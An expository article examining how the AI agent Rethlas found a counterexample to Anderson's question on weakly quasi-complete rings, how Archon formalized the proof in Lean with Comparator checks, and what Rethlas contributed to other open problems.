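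Jiang and colleagues use the same instruction when they restate the problem. They leave Problem 4a(ii), which concerns whether a certain property passes from a ring to its group rings, phrased as a question, so the instruction was probably specific to Anderson's question and not the group's standard format.

Rethlas's own files could settle the matter. According to *Natural-Language Proof Systems*, the agent's notes are timestamped, and the verification service logs each command it sends, including the statement to be checked. The group's public collection, frenzymath's *Rethlas Results*, lists Problem 8a among its raw outputs, but the collection's front page mentions no prompts, notes or search logs, and no run that tried to prove the implication.

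If the group did not know the answer, the instruction was a guess and did not reveal it, but it still saved the agent from spending part of its time on the wrong answer. If there was also a run in which Rethlas was told to prove the statement, its outcome would be worth knowing, because the statement is false. Rethlas could have given up, or the verification agent could have accepted a faulty proof. On the available evidence, it is safer to credit Rethlas with finding the counterexample than with working out which answer was correct.

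### From the problem list to formal fibers

In the broad search, Rethlas looked up the problem statement and its references, and found sources including the list of open problems and Farley's note on polynomial rings. Ju and colleagues credit this step with reducing the problem to finding a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete. But the problem file already contained the quotient test, and the reduction follows immediately from it.

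Farley's note was the more useful find because it contains a criterion for testing whether a domain is weakly quasi-complete using the prime ideals of its completion. The final proof depends on this criterion, which the problem file did not include. The blueprint cites it as Farley's Proposition 1.

The note also proves that k[X,Y]_(X,Y), the polynomial ring in X and Y over a field k, localized at (X,Y), is never weakly quasi-complete. A weakly quasi-complete ring with this ring as a quotient would therefore answer Anderson's question. In the focused search, Rethlas sent Matlas a query phrased as a theorem stating that such a ring exists.

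Apparently nobody had published such a theorem, but Matlas returned *Completely Controlling the Dimensions of Formal Fiber Rings at Prime Ideals*, by Sarah Fleming and five coauthors. Its abstract also states that a local ring exists with a prescribed relation to another ring. The abstract mentions neither quasi-complete rings nor polynomial quotients, so a keyword search would probably have missed the paper.

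The paper contains half of what a counterexample needs. It starts with a complete local UFD of dimension at least three and a prime ideal P in it. It then builds a smaller ring by adding elements one after another, so that P contains no nonzero element of the smaller ring but every prime ideal of greater height does. If P is zero, every nonzero prime ideal of the completion contains a nonzero element of the smaller ring. This is the condition in Farley's note, so the smaller ring is weakly quasi-complete.

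The other half is a bad quotient, which the construction makes harder to get. To keep the formal fibers manageable, Fleming and colleagues choose the added elements so that every prime element of the smaller ring stays prime in the completion, but the eventual counterexample depends on one that does not. At this point Rethlas noted only that research of this kind might help.

### Plans A, B and C

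Rethlas then drafted three plans. Ju and colleagues report that plans A and C failed after several attempts without clear progress, but they do not describe the attempts. Both plans are specific enough that a reader can see what was wrong with them, at least in their most natural forms.

Plan A was to start with a ring S that is not weakly quasi-complete, ideally k[X,Y]_(X,Y), and enlarge it to a weakly quasi-complete ring R that has S as a quotient. R would be a square-zero extension of S, meaning that any two elements of R that become zero in S have product zero. The simplest square-zero extension consists of the expressions s + tε, where s and t are in S and ε² = 0. Setting ε to zero gives back S.

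This cannot work for the simplest extension. Take rational coefficients and the ideals

Aₙ = (Y − pₙ(X)) + mⁿ

from the earlier example, where pₙ(X) is the power series of exp(X) − 1, cut off before the term in Xⁿ. These ideals decrease and have only zero in common, but each contains an element outside m². Now let Aₙε be the set of all tε with t in Aₙ. These sets are ideals of R, because multiplying tε by s + uε gives stε. They also decrease and have only zero in common.

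The maximal ideal of R consists of the elements s + tε with s in m. In a product of three such elements, the coefficient of ε lies in m². Each Aₙε contains an element tε with t outside m², so none of these ideals lies in the cube of the maximal ideal. R is therefore not weakly quasi-complete. A similar argument in the completion rules out every Noetherian square-zero extension of k[X,Y]_(X,Y), for any field k, so plan A could not have worked with the preferred choice of S.

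Plan C also started with a ring S that is not weakly quasi-complete, but placed it inside a larger, weakly quasi-complete ring W. The new ring, S + N, consists of all sums of an element of S and an element of N, the maximal ideal of W. Rethlas wanted to test whether adding the elements of N would make the new ring weakly quasi-complete.

For example, let S be k[X,Y]_(X,Y) and let W be the ring of power series in a new variable Z whose coefficients are fractions of polynomials in X and Y. Then S + N consists of the power series whose constant term lies in S, and setting Z to zero gives S as a quotient. But the ideals

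(Z) ⊂ (Z/X) ⊂ (Z/X²) ⊂ …

keep growing forever, because 1/X is not in S. A Noetherian ring has no such sequence, so S + N isn't Noetherian and falls outside Anderson's question. The same happens for every domain W with N ≠ 0, as long as S + N is to have S itself as its quotient by N.

Plan C allowed an alternative called a fibered product, which consists of pairs (s, w) whose entries agree in some common quotient of S and W. If the common quotient is k, the entries must have the same constant term. This ring can be Noetherian, but it contains the pairs (a, 0) with a in Aₙ, so the bad sequence in S is also present in the new ring.

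The published account does not show whether Rethlas discovered these obstructions or ran out of ideas. A specialist might have dismissed both plans within minutes. An agent loses little from a few failed attempts, and Rethlas kept searching the literature in the meantime.

Plan B was closer to the solution. Rethlas would use methods from the formal-fiber literature to construct a weakly quasi-complete domain A, then choose a non-prime ideal I of A so that the completion of A/I had an obvious defect. The final proof kept the first step, but the plan did not specify a completion, an ideal or a defect for the second. Choosing a non-prime ideal also made the proof harder than necessary, because A/I is then not a domain, and the criteria from Farley's note and the problem file apply only to domains.

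### Jensen's theorem and plan D

While attempting plans A and C, Rethlas kept studying how a local ring relates to its completion, which led it to Jensen's theorem. Unlike the theorem Matlas had returned, Jensen's does not require the completion itself to be a UFD.

Rethlas could now look for a completion in which unique factorization fails, and it chose T, the ring of power series in x, y and z with x² = yz. Plan D, which became the strategy of the final proof, was to apply Jensen's theorem to T to get A, and use the ideal Q = (x,y) to find the bad quotient A/aA.

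Plan D takes the quotient by a prime ideal, whereas plan B had called for one that is not prime. A/aA is therefore a domain, and since it is also one-dimensional, Anderson's criterion from the problem file applies. Plan B had not specified the obvious defect that the quotient should have. In plan D, the defect is that the completion of A/aA is not a domain. The agent had been missing Jensen's theorem, but the last step of the proof uses a fact it had from the start.

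Rethlas wrote the argument as three lemmas and a main theorem. One lemma describes T and Q, another applies Jensen's theorem, and the last shows that A is weakly quasi-complete but has a bad quotient. The verification agent accepted this blueprint, and the run ended. Ju and colleagues mention no rejected drafts but don't give the number of rounds, so it is unclear whether the proof passed on its first submission.

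### Whether Matlas found Jensen's theorem

Ju and colleagues describe how Rethlas found Jensen's theorem in two ways. In their overview of the proof, they write that Matlas located it. In their account of the run, they write that Matlas found the paper by Fleming and coauthors, and that continued investigation of related work led to Jensen's theorem, but they don't name the tool used for that step.

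The blueprint fits the second description better. For each external theorem, it gives a paper identifier, a theorem number and an arXiv number. For Jensen's theorem, the identifier is the DOI (the permanent code of a published article), and the arXiv number is "none". Searching arXiv for the article's title finds no copy. Since the test version of Matlas held only statements from arXiv, it could not have returned the theorem from Jensen's own paper. In the public code, which is slightly newer than the run, the search tool is called search_arxiv_theorems, and *Natural-Language Proof Systems* lists an arXiv number as part of every result.

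The other two external citations have no arXiv number either. The identifier for Farley's note is a code from the journal, and the one for Anderson's chapter is the improvised label "Anderson-2014-Chapter". The three identifiers are so different that the agent probably filled in these fields itself instead of copying them from a database. As far as the blueprint shows, none of the theorems cited in the proof came directly from Matlas.

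Matlas may still have led to Jensen's theorem indirectly. Mathematicians often restate earlier theorems in their papers, as Fleming and her coauthors do with several lemmas, so Matlas could have returned a restatement of Jensen's result from someone else's preprint. It could also have returned a closely related theorem. *Semilocal Generic Formal Fibers* is on arXiv and answers a similar question for domains in general. An agent that found it and then searched the web for a version about UFDs would easily have found Jensen's article, *Completions of UFDs with Semi-Local Formal Fibers*.

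Rethlas is less likely to have taken the simpler route of following a citation from the paper that Matlas returned, because that paper does not seem to cite Jensen's article. The base model may instead have learned the theorem in training and searched only to confirm it.

Rethlas seems most likely to have found the article through a web search that followed up leads from Matlas. This matches the instructions for its search skill, which call for using Matlas first and then the web. It does not explain how Rethlas got the exact wording of the theorem, which the blueprint quotes in full even though the article appeared in a subscription journal.

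Ju and colleagues attribute the search's success largely to Matlas in the conclusions of both the April and May versions, but the evidence supports only the claim that one Matlas query pointed Rethlas to the right body of research. The query was valuable because neither the problem file nor the title of Farley's note mentions formal fibers. But Farley's criterion is about prime ideals in the completion, and a web search for that condition might have led to the same papers. Only a run without Matlas could show how much the query contributed.

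### The literature and the people

Two press descriptions of Rethlas have some basis but overstate what happened in the search for the proof. Press accounts have described the system as processing decades of mathematical literature, and the headline of the *Independent* article that Peking University reprinted includes the phrase "without human input".

The Matlas index, which the group had built beforehand, covered decades of work, since arXiv dates from 1991. A query returns only a short list of statements, and the agent reads those and anything it looks up afterwards. Ju and colleagues name just four works that Rethlas found during the run, all from after 2005: the problem list, Farley's note, the paper by Fleming and her coauthors, and Jensen's article. Rethlas must have seen other search results, but a few recent papers were enough. Chevalley's 1943 article was already among the references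 in the problem file.

Ju and colleagues report no hints or corrections during the run, so the claim about human input is accurate in that important respect. But beforehand, people had chosen the problem, supplied the known results that came with it, and apparently told the agent to prove that a counterexample exists. They had also written the skills and built the search engine. After the run, they rewrote the proof to make it easier to read, without changing its logic, and Shiji Lyu checked it.

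Ju and colleagues' statement that the only human intervention was to download paywalled articles refers to Archon's work in Lean. The account of the Anderson run doesn't mention the folder where users can supply papers. It was probably empty, since Rethlas had to search for the problem list and Farley's note, the two papers a user would most likely have put there.

People also chose which run to report. The successful run they reported took 45 minutes, but Ju and colleagues do not state how many times they ran Rethlas on the question. If there were earlier failures, or a long run in the opposite direction, the total computing time was higher than 45 minutes.

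## What the computer check in Lean added

The group gave Rethlas's accepted blueprint to Archon to rewrite in Lean. Ju and colleagues report that Archon had to fill gaps in the blueprint, but they mention no false step in it. Most of the work went into Jensen's theorem, which the blueprint quotes without proof.

### How Archon works

Archon runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with Claude Opus 4.6, according to its public code page, frenzymath's *Archon*. The proof therefore passed from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one, which makes it less likely that both made the same error.

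Archon first splits the informal proof into Lean files that state the definitions and lemmas but omit the proofs. The word "sorry" stands in for each missing proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning. A Lean agent then tries to replace every "sorry" with a proof. When it gets stuck, it reports to a plan agent, which reconsiders the strategy from a fresh context and assigns a revised task. Finally, Archon confirms that no "sorry" or extra axiom remains and tidies the code.

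The Lean agent can also get mathematical help in ordinary English. It usually sends a short request to Google's Gemini, but it can call Rethlas when it meets a serious obstacle. Ju and colleagues describe no such call in the Anderson project, so Rethlas may have contributed nothing beyond the blueprint. The public version of Archon has only a simplified helper that makes a single call to an outside model. frenzymath sees no obvious loss from this, probably because Claude Code checks and refines the answers.

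Archon's work seems to have led to few changes in the written proof. The edited versions by Ju and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues still leave out an argument that Archon had to supply.

### Size and cost

The finished project has 19,448 lines of Lean in 42 files. About 15,000 of those lines prove the case of Jensen's theorem that the counterexample needs. Archon drew on six outside papers, by Anderson, Farley, Jensen, Heitmann, Loepp and Chevalley. It also formalized Chevalley's result that complete rings are quasi-complete, although the main proof does not use it.

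Archon ran for about 80 hours within one week. Ju and colleagues estimate, from interviews with contributors to Mathlib, that an experienced person writes 150 to 250 lines of Lean a day. At that pace, one person would need 78 to 130 working days for the project. This comparison somewhat overstates Archon's advantage because its code is wordy. Single proofs often run to hundreds of lines, and an expert would probably have needed fewer.

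The group used three Claude subscriptions at $200 a month each, and the project took about 70% of each account's weekly allowance, worth roughly $100 in total. Paying by usage would have cost much more. Archon's two earlier formalizations of First Proof problems cost $1,200 for 50 hours and $750 for 30 hours, or about $25 an hour. At that rate, the Anderson project would have cost $2,000.

### A step missing from Rethlas's text

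Rethlas's blueprint asserts but does not fully prove the isomorphism given by the substitution x = uv, y = u² and z = v², which turns elements of T into power series in u and v. Its proof that T is a domain depends on the substitution being injective, meaning that only zero becomes zero, but the blueprint does not show this.

To close the gap, one has to show that any power series f in x, y and z that becomes zero in u and v is a multiple of x² − yz. Archon did this by defining the quotient g coefficient by coefficient. Ju and colleagues do not print the formula, but one that works is

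g(i, j, k) = f(i+2, j, k) + f(i+4, j−1, k−1) + f(i+6, j−2, k−2) + …

Here f(i, j, k) is the coefficient of xⁱyʲzᵏ in f, and similarly for g. The sum stops when an exponent would become negative. For example, x⁴ − y²z² becomes u⁴v⁴ − u⁴v⁴ = 0. The formula gives g the coefficient 1 at x² and at yz and 0 everywhere else, and indeed

(x² − yz)(x² + yz) = x⁴ − y²z².

In general, multiplying g by x² − yz automatically gives back every coefficient of f with i ≥ 2. The coefficients with i = 0 or 1 are correct precisely because f becomes zero in u and v.

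The earlier argument, which replaces each x² by yz, is shorter. Ju and colleagues count a second omission, the unproved claim that T has as many elements as the complex numbers. Archon worked out that this depends on how many complex numbers there are, and found the fact it needed about infinite sizes in Mathlib. Both claims in the blueprint were true, so Archon's additions completed the proof without changing the overall argument.

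### The details behind Jensen's theorem

Filling the gaps in the cited literature took far more work. The ring A is the union of a chain of subrings with uncountably many steps, each of which deals with one item on a list of requirements. Mathematicians number such steps with ordinals, which extend the sequence 0, 1, 2, ... beyond the finite numbers. Most steps enlarge the ring from the step before. A limit step has no immediate predecessor, so its ring is the union of all the earlier ones.

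The papers by Jensen, Heitmann and Loepp describe how to define the rings recursively, taking unions at the limit steps. In Lean, Archon had to specify what each step passes on to the next and prove that the required properties still hold after both ordinary and limit steps. For each step, it made a single record containing the ring, its relation to the previous ring, a bound on its size and other properties needed for later steps.

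This was Archon's second attempt. In the first, it used Zorn's lemma, a standard theorem that guarantees a maximal member in certain ordered collections. But Jensen's construction requires control over the stages leading to that member, which the lemma doesn't give.

Archon had also assumed that every set with fewer elements than the complex numbers is countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. This is the continuum hypothesis, which can't be proved or disproved from the usual axioms of set theory. Without it, some of the subrings might be uncountable but still smaller than T, so an argument that treats them as countable fails.

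The later steps then failed because Archon could not prove the size bounds they required. According to Ju and colleagues, it traced the failure to these two causes without human help and rebuilt the construction over several sessions. In the new version, the ring at step α has at most

max(ℵ₀, number of steps up to α)

elements, where ℵ₀ is the size of the set of integers. Each step has fewer predecessors than there are complex numbers, so the ring is always smaller than T and there are enough elements left to choose from.

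Archon introduced these mistakes, which are not in the source papers. They show why the formal check is useful, because Lean required a proof of countability where a referee reading English could easily have accepted the word "countable" without one.

Archon also replaced an argument by Heitmann. Suppose R is one of the rings in the chain, and c, y₁ and y₂ are elements of R such that y₁ and y₂ share no prime factor and

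c = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂

for some x₁ and x₂ in T. For A to have completion T, such an equation must eventually hold with coefficients in A itself. The construction therefore forms a larger ring that contains suitable x₁ and x₂. It takes the elements that belong both to R[x₁, 1/y₂] and to R[x₂, 1/y₁], and then adds some inverses. The new ring must again be a UFD.

Heitmann proves this with Krull domains, a class of rings that includes UFDs. Mathlib had no definition of them, so Archon would have had to formalize much of their theory first. Archon instead used Kaplansky's criterion, by which a domain is a UFD exactly when every nonzero prime ideal contains a prime element.

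The criterion suits this ring because its prime ideals fall into two cases. A prime ideal that contains y₁ or y₂ also contains one of their prime factors, which remains prime in the new ring. For any other prime ideal, inverting y₁ and y₂ turns both of the rings above into the same UFD, and a prime element found there can be adjusted to lie in the original ideal.

Kaplansky's criterion is a standard result, but it doesn't appear in any of the project's papers. Archon seems to have drawn it from its training and chosen it to avoid the missing theory. Finding such a route is useful in formalization, though it adds nothing new to algebra.

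### What the check establishes

Lean's kernel accepted the complete proof, so the theorem follows from Lean's axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists three standard axioms: logically equivalent statements are equal, related elements become equal in a quotient, and an element can be chosen from any nonempty collection.

Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. A project could define "quasi-complete" incorrectly and then correctly prove a theorem about the wrong property. Such a mistake would be hard to spot in more than 19,000 lines of code. Ju and colleagues therefore used Comparator, a tool that the Lean developers originally built to judge language models' proofs in a competition.

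Lean's Comparator needs a short file, called the challenge, that contains the theorem with "sorry" in place of its proof. According to the *Comparator* documentation, the tool builds the challenge and the full project in a sandbox so that the project's code cannot tamper with the check. It confirms that the theorem and every definition it depends on are the same in both, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Finally, it checks the proof again with Lean's kernel.

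A person then has to read only the challenge, which for Anderson's question is about 30 lines long. It defines the two properties and states that some Noetherian local ring has the weak property but not the strong one. The definitions match Anderson's except that they also include k = 0, for which the condition always holds because m⁰ is the whole ring.

The human review is necessary because Comparator does not check that the challenge states the intended theorem. For example, "local ring" in Lean does not imply "Noetherian", so the theorem has to require both. If the challenge had omitted "Noetherian", Comparator would still have accepted the project, but a non-Noetherian ring would not answer Anderson's question. A later version of Archon adds a safeguard at an earlier stage by letting a mathematician freeze selected statements so that no agent can change them.

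The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, because such proofs may exploit a bug in the system even if nobody intended it. It now recommends checking them by running Comparator with several independently written kernels. Ju and colleagues do not mention a second kernel. The risk of such an exploit seems very small here, and anyone can repeat the check because the code is public.

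T, Q and A do not appear in the challenge theorem, so a pass from Comparator does not by itself show that Rethlas's argument works. As evidence that it does, Ju and colleagues give a table matching the steps of the English proof to named parts of the Lean code. The Lean proof keeps Rethlas's strategy. It uses the same ring T, shows that Q is not principal and reaches the same bad quotient A/aA.

Shiji Lyu checked the informal proof and could judge its English text directly, but a mathematician reading a one-page proof would normally take Jensen's published theorem on trust. The Lean proof removes the need for that trust, at least for the ring T.

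### The human work

People downloaded the paywalled papers that Archon could not get and put them in the project's folder, and Archon converted the PDFs to text. Someone also had to review the challenge, but Ju and colleagues count only the downloads as human intervention.

The group's general description of Archon suggests slightly more human involvement. Human experts prepare the references at the start of a project, with help from the agent. The group also reports that an explicit instruction to follow trustworthy references saved considerable time in its experiments. Choosing good sources and deciding how far to rely on them takes some mathematical judgment, though it isn't the same as proving a lemma.

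### With and without a human blueprint

Ju and colleagues also tested whether mathematical guidance would speed Archon up. They saved the project when three proofs were still open, all about the UFD step that Heitmann had handled with Krull domains, and ran two copies from that point. One received a detailed proof written by a human supervisor, and the other continued alone.

| Branch | Sessions | Time to finish |
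|---|---|---|
| With human blueprint | 1 | 2 h 12 min |
| Without guidance | 2 | 3 h 43 min |

The guided copy needed about 41% less time. It kept to Kaplansky's criterion and took from the supervisor's route, which used Krull domains, only the intermediate results that helped with both approaches.

Each branch was run only once, so the difference could be partly or entirely due to chance. The times also leave out the supervisor's work on the blueprint, a seven-step proof with an extra lemma. If writing it took longer than the 91 minutes it saved, the guidance shortened the agent's work without saving human time.

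A short hint may be more worthwhile when an agent is taking the wrong approach. In one of the First Proof problems, Archon had spent a long time trying to locate the roots of a polynomial using complex analysis that Mathlib did not contain. A supervisor wrote "Use Vieta's formulas", which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients, and Archon finished the step within an hour.

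## Other open problems Rethlas has worked on

Anderson's question is one of eight problems in the May 2026 paper by Jiang and colleagues. Six come from the 2014 list of open problems in commutative ring theory. The other two come from Daniel Erman and Steven Sam's 2017 survey of Boij–Söderberg theory, which studies how many generators and relations a module can have. A module is like a vector space, but its scalars come from a ring. Rethlas wrote all eight proofs without human help, and experts then checked them.

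| Problem | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4a(i) | Does the finite conductor property pass from a G-GCD ring to its group rings? | No |
| 4a(ii) | Does quasi-coherence pass to them? | No |
| 8a | Is every weakly quasi-complete ring quasi-complete? | No |
| 21 | Do the integer-valued polynomials over a domain always form a biring? | No |
| 35 | Does a certain condition on ideals give every almost GCD domain finite t-character? | Yes |
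| 37b | Is a three-dimensional UFD constructed by J. David locally Jaffard? | Yes |
| Erman–Sam 6.1 | Does every admissible table of numbers come from a module over one of two given rings? | No |
| Erman–Sam 6.2 | Does every such table come from a module over some ring in a larger family? | No |

Problem 21 concerns polynomials that map a domain D into itself. For example, X(X − 1)/2 maps the integers into themselves, although its coefficients are not integers. If these polynomials formed a biring, every such polynomial in two variables would be a finite sum of products f(X)h(Y), where f and h are such polynomials in one variable. Rethlas constructed a domain D and a polynomial g for which g(XY) is not a sum of this kind.

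The proof for Problem 35 combines four published results by M. Zafrullah. For Problem 37b, mathematicians already knew that David's ring is Jaffard, meaning that each new polynomial variable raises its dimension by exactly one. Rethlas proved that the ring's localization at every prime ideal is also Jaffard.

Rethlas answered Erman and Sam's Question 6.1 with a counterexample that takes only a few lines, which suggests that few people had looked for one. The counterexample is the table (1, 2, 9, 8) in degrees 0, 6, 20 and 21. Over the polynomials in x, y and z, it would describe a finite-dimensional quotient by two homogeneous equations, which is impossible because two such equations in three unknowns always leave at least a curve of solutions. In the second ring, which is similar except that xy − yx = z, the polynomial 1 − 2t⁶ + 9t²⁰ − 8t²¹ would have to be zero at t = −1, but its value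 there is 16.

Liu credits Rethlas with eight problems from the 2014 list and mentions the Boij–Söderberg questions separately, but the paper cited for this includes only six from that list. Another paper on the group's results page concerns a "Problem 19" on integer-valued polynomials, which may also come from the 2014 list, so the total could exceed six.

Anderson's question is the only one of the eight problems with a Lean proof, and the only one for which Jiang and colleagues name a checker, Shiji Lyu. The paper offers less independent confirmation for the other seven, and four of its six authors belong to the Rethlas team. However, the proofs are short enough for other specialists to check.

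### Problem 4a(i): relations in a group ring

In a finite conductor ring R, the ideal aR ∩ bR of common multiples of any two elements a and b is finitely generated. So is the annihilator of any element c, the set of all r in R with rc = 0. Every UFD is a finite conductor ring, because the common multiples of two elements are the multiples of their least common multiple, and only zero annihilates a nonzero element. UFDs also belong to the larger class of G-GCD rings, which the problem is about.

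For a group G, the group ring RG consists of finite sums of elements of G with coefficients in R, multiplied using the group law. Problem 4a(i) is whether the finite conductor property passes from a G-GCD ring R to RG when G is abelian and finitely generated.

Rethlas started with a ring A that Sarah Glaz, one of the authors of the 2014 list, had published in 2000. A is a UFD in which 1 + 1 = 0, and it is not coherent. This means that it has elements a₁, …, aₘ with an unusually complicated set of relations, where a relation is a list (ξ₁, …, ξₘ) with

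a₁ξ₁ + … + aₘξₘ = 0.

No finite set of relations generates all the others. A is still a finite conductor ring, but Rethlas found a group ring in which these relations become part of an annihilator.

The group is (Z/2)ᵐ, which has m commuting generators g₁, …, gₘ with gᵢ² = 1. Let B be its group ring over A, and set εᵢ = gᵢ + 1. Then

εᵢ² = gᵢ² + 2gᵢ + 1 = 1 + 0 + 1 = 0.

Every element of B is a unique sum of products of different ε's with coefficients in A. The element whose annihilator causes the trouble is

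f = a₁ε₁ + … + aₘεₘ.

For m = 2, multiplying f by ξ₁ε₂ + ξ₂ε₁ gives

(a₁ε₁ + a₂ε₂)(ξ₁ε₂ + ξ₂ε₁)
= a₁ξ₁ε₁ε₂ + a₁ξ₂ε₁² + a₂ξ₁ε₂² + a₂ξ₂ε₁ε₂
= (a₁ξ₁ + a₂ξ₂)ε₁ε₂.

The squares vanish, so the product is zero exactly when (ξ₁, ξ₂) is a relation between a₁ and a₂.

This case shows how the multiplication works but does not give a counterexample. In a UFD, one can divide a₁ and a₂ by their greatest common divisor to get b₁ and b₂, and every relation is then a multiple of (b₂, b₁). (The usual minus sign makes no difference when 1 + 1 = 0.) A single relation therefore generates all the others, so the counterexample needs at least three elements. For m = 3, the multiplier is

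ξ₁ε₂ε₃ + ξ₂ε₁ε₃ + ξ₃ε₁ε₂,

and its product with f is (a₁ξ₁ + a₂ξ₂ + a₃ξ₃)ε₁ε₂ε₃. In general, each ξᵢ goes with the product of all the ε's except εᵢ.

Suppose finitely many elements generate the annihilator of f. Multiplying each of them by all 2ᵐ products of ε's gives a finite list that generates the annihilator using only coefficients from A. Multiplication by f adds one ε to every term, so if an element annihilates f, the sum of its terms with exactly m − 1 ε's also annihilates f. Taking those terms from each element of the list would give a finite set that generates all the relations, which is impossible. The annihilator of f is therefore not finitely generated, and B is not a finite conductor ring.

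Problem 4a(ii) is the same question for quasi-coherent rings, in which every annihilator is a finitely generated ideal, and so is the set of common multiples of any finite number of elements. Every quasi-coherent ring is a finite conductor ring, so B is not quasi-coherent either. The same idea therefore solves both problems, although they are counted separately. Jiang and colleagues print the construction again for the second problem, but one sentence would have been enough.

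As with Anderson's question, the main ingredient had been published long before the list appeared. Rethlas added the group ring that turns relations into annihilators.

### A conjecture in p-adic Hodge theory

People gave Rethlas finished statements of the commutative algebra problems, but mathematicians in p-adic Hodge theory, a branch of geometry over the p-adic numbers, used it while they were still working out what to prove.

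The problem concerns vector bundles on a curve. A vector bundle of rank r attaches an r-dimensional vector space to each point of the curve. A Higgs bundle is a vector bundle with a Higgs field θ, which is locally an r × r matrix of differentials. The p-adic Simpson correspondence translates Higgs bundles into another kind of bundle, but the translation depends on the choice of a lifting, which is roughly a slight thickening of the curve.

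In *Lift-independence problem in the p-adic Simpson correspondence for curves*, Pan and Yu (2026) call a Higgs bundle lift-independent if every lifting gives the same translation. All Higgs bundles with θ = 0 are lift-independent, and they ask whether any others are.

The mathematicians knew that it could, but Ju and colleagues report that calculations in small ranks suggested such cases were exceptional. The mathematicians first replaced lift-independence with a weaker condition that is easier to calculate with, cohomological lift-independence. They then conjectured that this condition implies θ = 0 under three further assumptions:

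- The Higgs bundle is semistable, a standard restriction on the smaller Higgs bundles inside it.
- It is nilpotent, meaning that some power of θ is zero.
- The genus g of the curve, which measures its complexity, is much larger than the rank.

Rethlas proved the conjecture without assuming nilpotency and replaced "much larger" with g ≥ r² + 1, so a genus of 10 is enough for rank 3.

Pan and Yu's proof suggests where this bound comes from. If θ is not zero, cohomological lift-independence implies that a certain sheaf (a generalization of a vector bundle) has at least 3g − 3 independent global sections. Semistability implies that it has at most 2g − 2 plus its rank. An r × r matrix has r² entries, which gives the simple estimate r² − 1 for this rank. Therefore

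3g − 3 ≤ (2g − 2) + (r² − 1),

or g ≤ r². A genus of r² + 1 or more rules this out, so θ must be zero.

In their September 2026 version, Pan and Yu use a better estimate for the rank and treat the borderline case separately. They need only r ≤ √g + 1, which lowers the required genus for rank 3 from 10 to 4. They also prove that nilpotency follows from cohomological lift-independence whenever r ≤ g, which explains why Rethlas did not need to assume nilpotency.

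The mathematicians also asked whether the condition on the genus was necessary. Rethlas found several counterexamples when the condition was dropped. Ju and colleagues describe one of genus 2 and rank 36, which exists for every sufficiently large prime p. It is based on a covering of one curve by another that Aaron Landesman and Daniel Litt had used to solve Prill's problem, a question in complex geometry.

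The upper curve has 36 points above each point of the lower curve, and the functions on those 36 points form a 36-dimensional vector space. The Higgs field θ multiplies these functions by a fixed differential λ on the upper curve. For every differential α on the upper curve, the 36 values of λα above each point of the lower curve add up to zero. This makes the Higgs bundle cohomologically lift-independent, and a further argument proves that it is lift-independent. No power of λ is zero, so θ is not nilpotent.

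This example shows that Rethlas's stronger theorem needs some condition on the genus. It does not refute the version of the mathematicians' conjecture without the genus condition, because the conjecture assumed nilpotency. Pan and Yu also give nilpotent examples with nonzero θ, in rank g + 1 on every curve of genus g at least 2, and these do refute that version. In genus 2, the examples have rank 3. Ranks above √g + 1 and up to g remain undecided, which in genus 9 means ranks 5 to 9.

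Ju and colleagues suggest that mathematicians might have needed years to find the rank-36 example. Nobody can test that, but a specialist in p-adic Hodge theory would have had little reason to read about Prill's problem. But people chose the question, found the condition that made it manageable and proposed the first conjecture.

Pan and Yu say they used Rethlas for exploration, proof search and exposition, and independently checked everything they adopted from it. They do not separate its contributions from their own, so it is unclear whether the better bound or the examples of rank g + 1 came from Rethlas.

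### Two problems from Brezis's list

In 2023, the French analyst Haïm Brezis published a list of his favourite open problems. Rethlas solved two of them, Problems 5.1 and 5.3, and the answer to both is yes. Dou and Jin (2026), who work at Peking University but are not on the Rethlas team, checked the proofs in *Degenerate constants in degree inequalities for Sobolev circle maps*.

The problems concern maps f from the unit circle to itself. The degree of f counts how many times f(x) winds around the circle as x goes around once. For a number δ > 0, let I(δ, f) be the integral of 1/|x − y|² over all pairs of points x and y with |f(x) − f(y)| ≥ δ. A theorem from 2007 states that

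|deg f| ≤ C · I(√3, f)

for every continuous f, with a fixed constant C. The inequality also holds for smaller δ, but it becomes weak because the integral grows without limit as δ approaches zero, unless f is constant. In Problem 5.3, Brezis asked whether an extra factor of δ could make up for this:

|deg f| ≤ c · δ · I(δ, f).

Rethlas's proof applies the 2007 theorem to a power fⁿ instead of f. Raising a point of the circle to the nth power multiplies its angle by n, so fⁿ winds around n times as often as f. Suppose δ is the distance between two points 10° apart, which is about 0.17, and take n = 12. If f(x) and f(y) are less than 10° apart, their twelfth powers are less than 120° apart, and the distance between those powers is less than √3. Every pair that counts towards I(√3, f¹²) therefore also counts towards I(δ, f), and

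12 |deg f| ≤ C · I(√3, f¹²) ≤ C · I(δ, f).

Dividing by 12 improves the old bound by a factor of 12. For general δ, taking n roughly proportional to 1/δ gives the factor Brezis wanted.

Problem 5.1 is about a similar integral that depends on an exponent p and diverges as p approaches 1. Brezis asked whether a factor of p − 1 could offset the divergence. Rethlas applied a known inequality for p = 2 to all the powers of f and took a weighted average of the results.

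There is better evidence that people had tried to solve Problem 5.3 than that they had tried Anderson's question. Brezis had already posed Problem 5.3 in 2006. Nguyen, who had also proved the 2007 theorem, solved the version for spheres of dimension two and higher in *A refined estimate for the topological degree* (2017) and noted that the circle was still open. Hernández proved a related inequality for the circle in *Towards a refined estimate for topological degree in one dimension* (2022). At least two mathematicians had therefore published work on the question without finding an argument that fits on a page. The Brezis result may be a more impressive discovery than the Anderson counterexample, although it received less attention.

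### The public results list

In June 2026, frenzymath's public list of Rethlas results covered the problems above and the one on algebraic groups that Brian Conrad had suggested. It also included eleven papers by people who had used Rethlas to "solve or assist with" their research, nine in algebraic geometry and related areas and two in commutative algebra. "Solve or assist with" could mean anything from a complete proof to help with one lemma.

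One of the eleven is Li's *A Counterexample to Bhatt-Lurie's Cohomological Dimension Conjecture* (2026). Bhargav Bhatt and Jacob Lurie had conjectured that a ring's dimension limits the degrees in which a certain cohomology can be nonzero. Li gives rings of dimension d with nonzero cohomology in degree d + 1. The conjecture does hold for excellent rings, which include most of the rings geometers use. The list does not describe what Rethlas contributed.

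By November, Liu could also report results on phase retrieval and the geometric Langlands program, a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, and a counterexample that led to the paper *Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of matroids need not be unimodal* (2026). The people who checked each paper's proofs are usually its authors.

### How many problems Rethlas failed to solve

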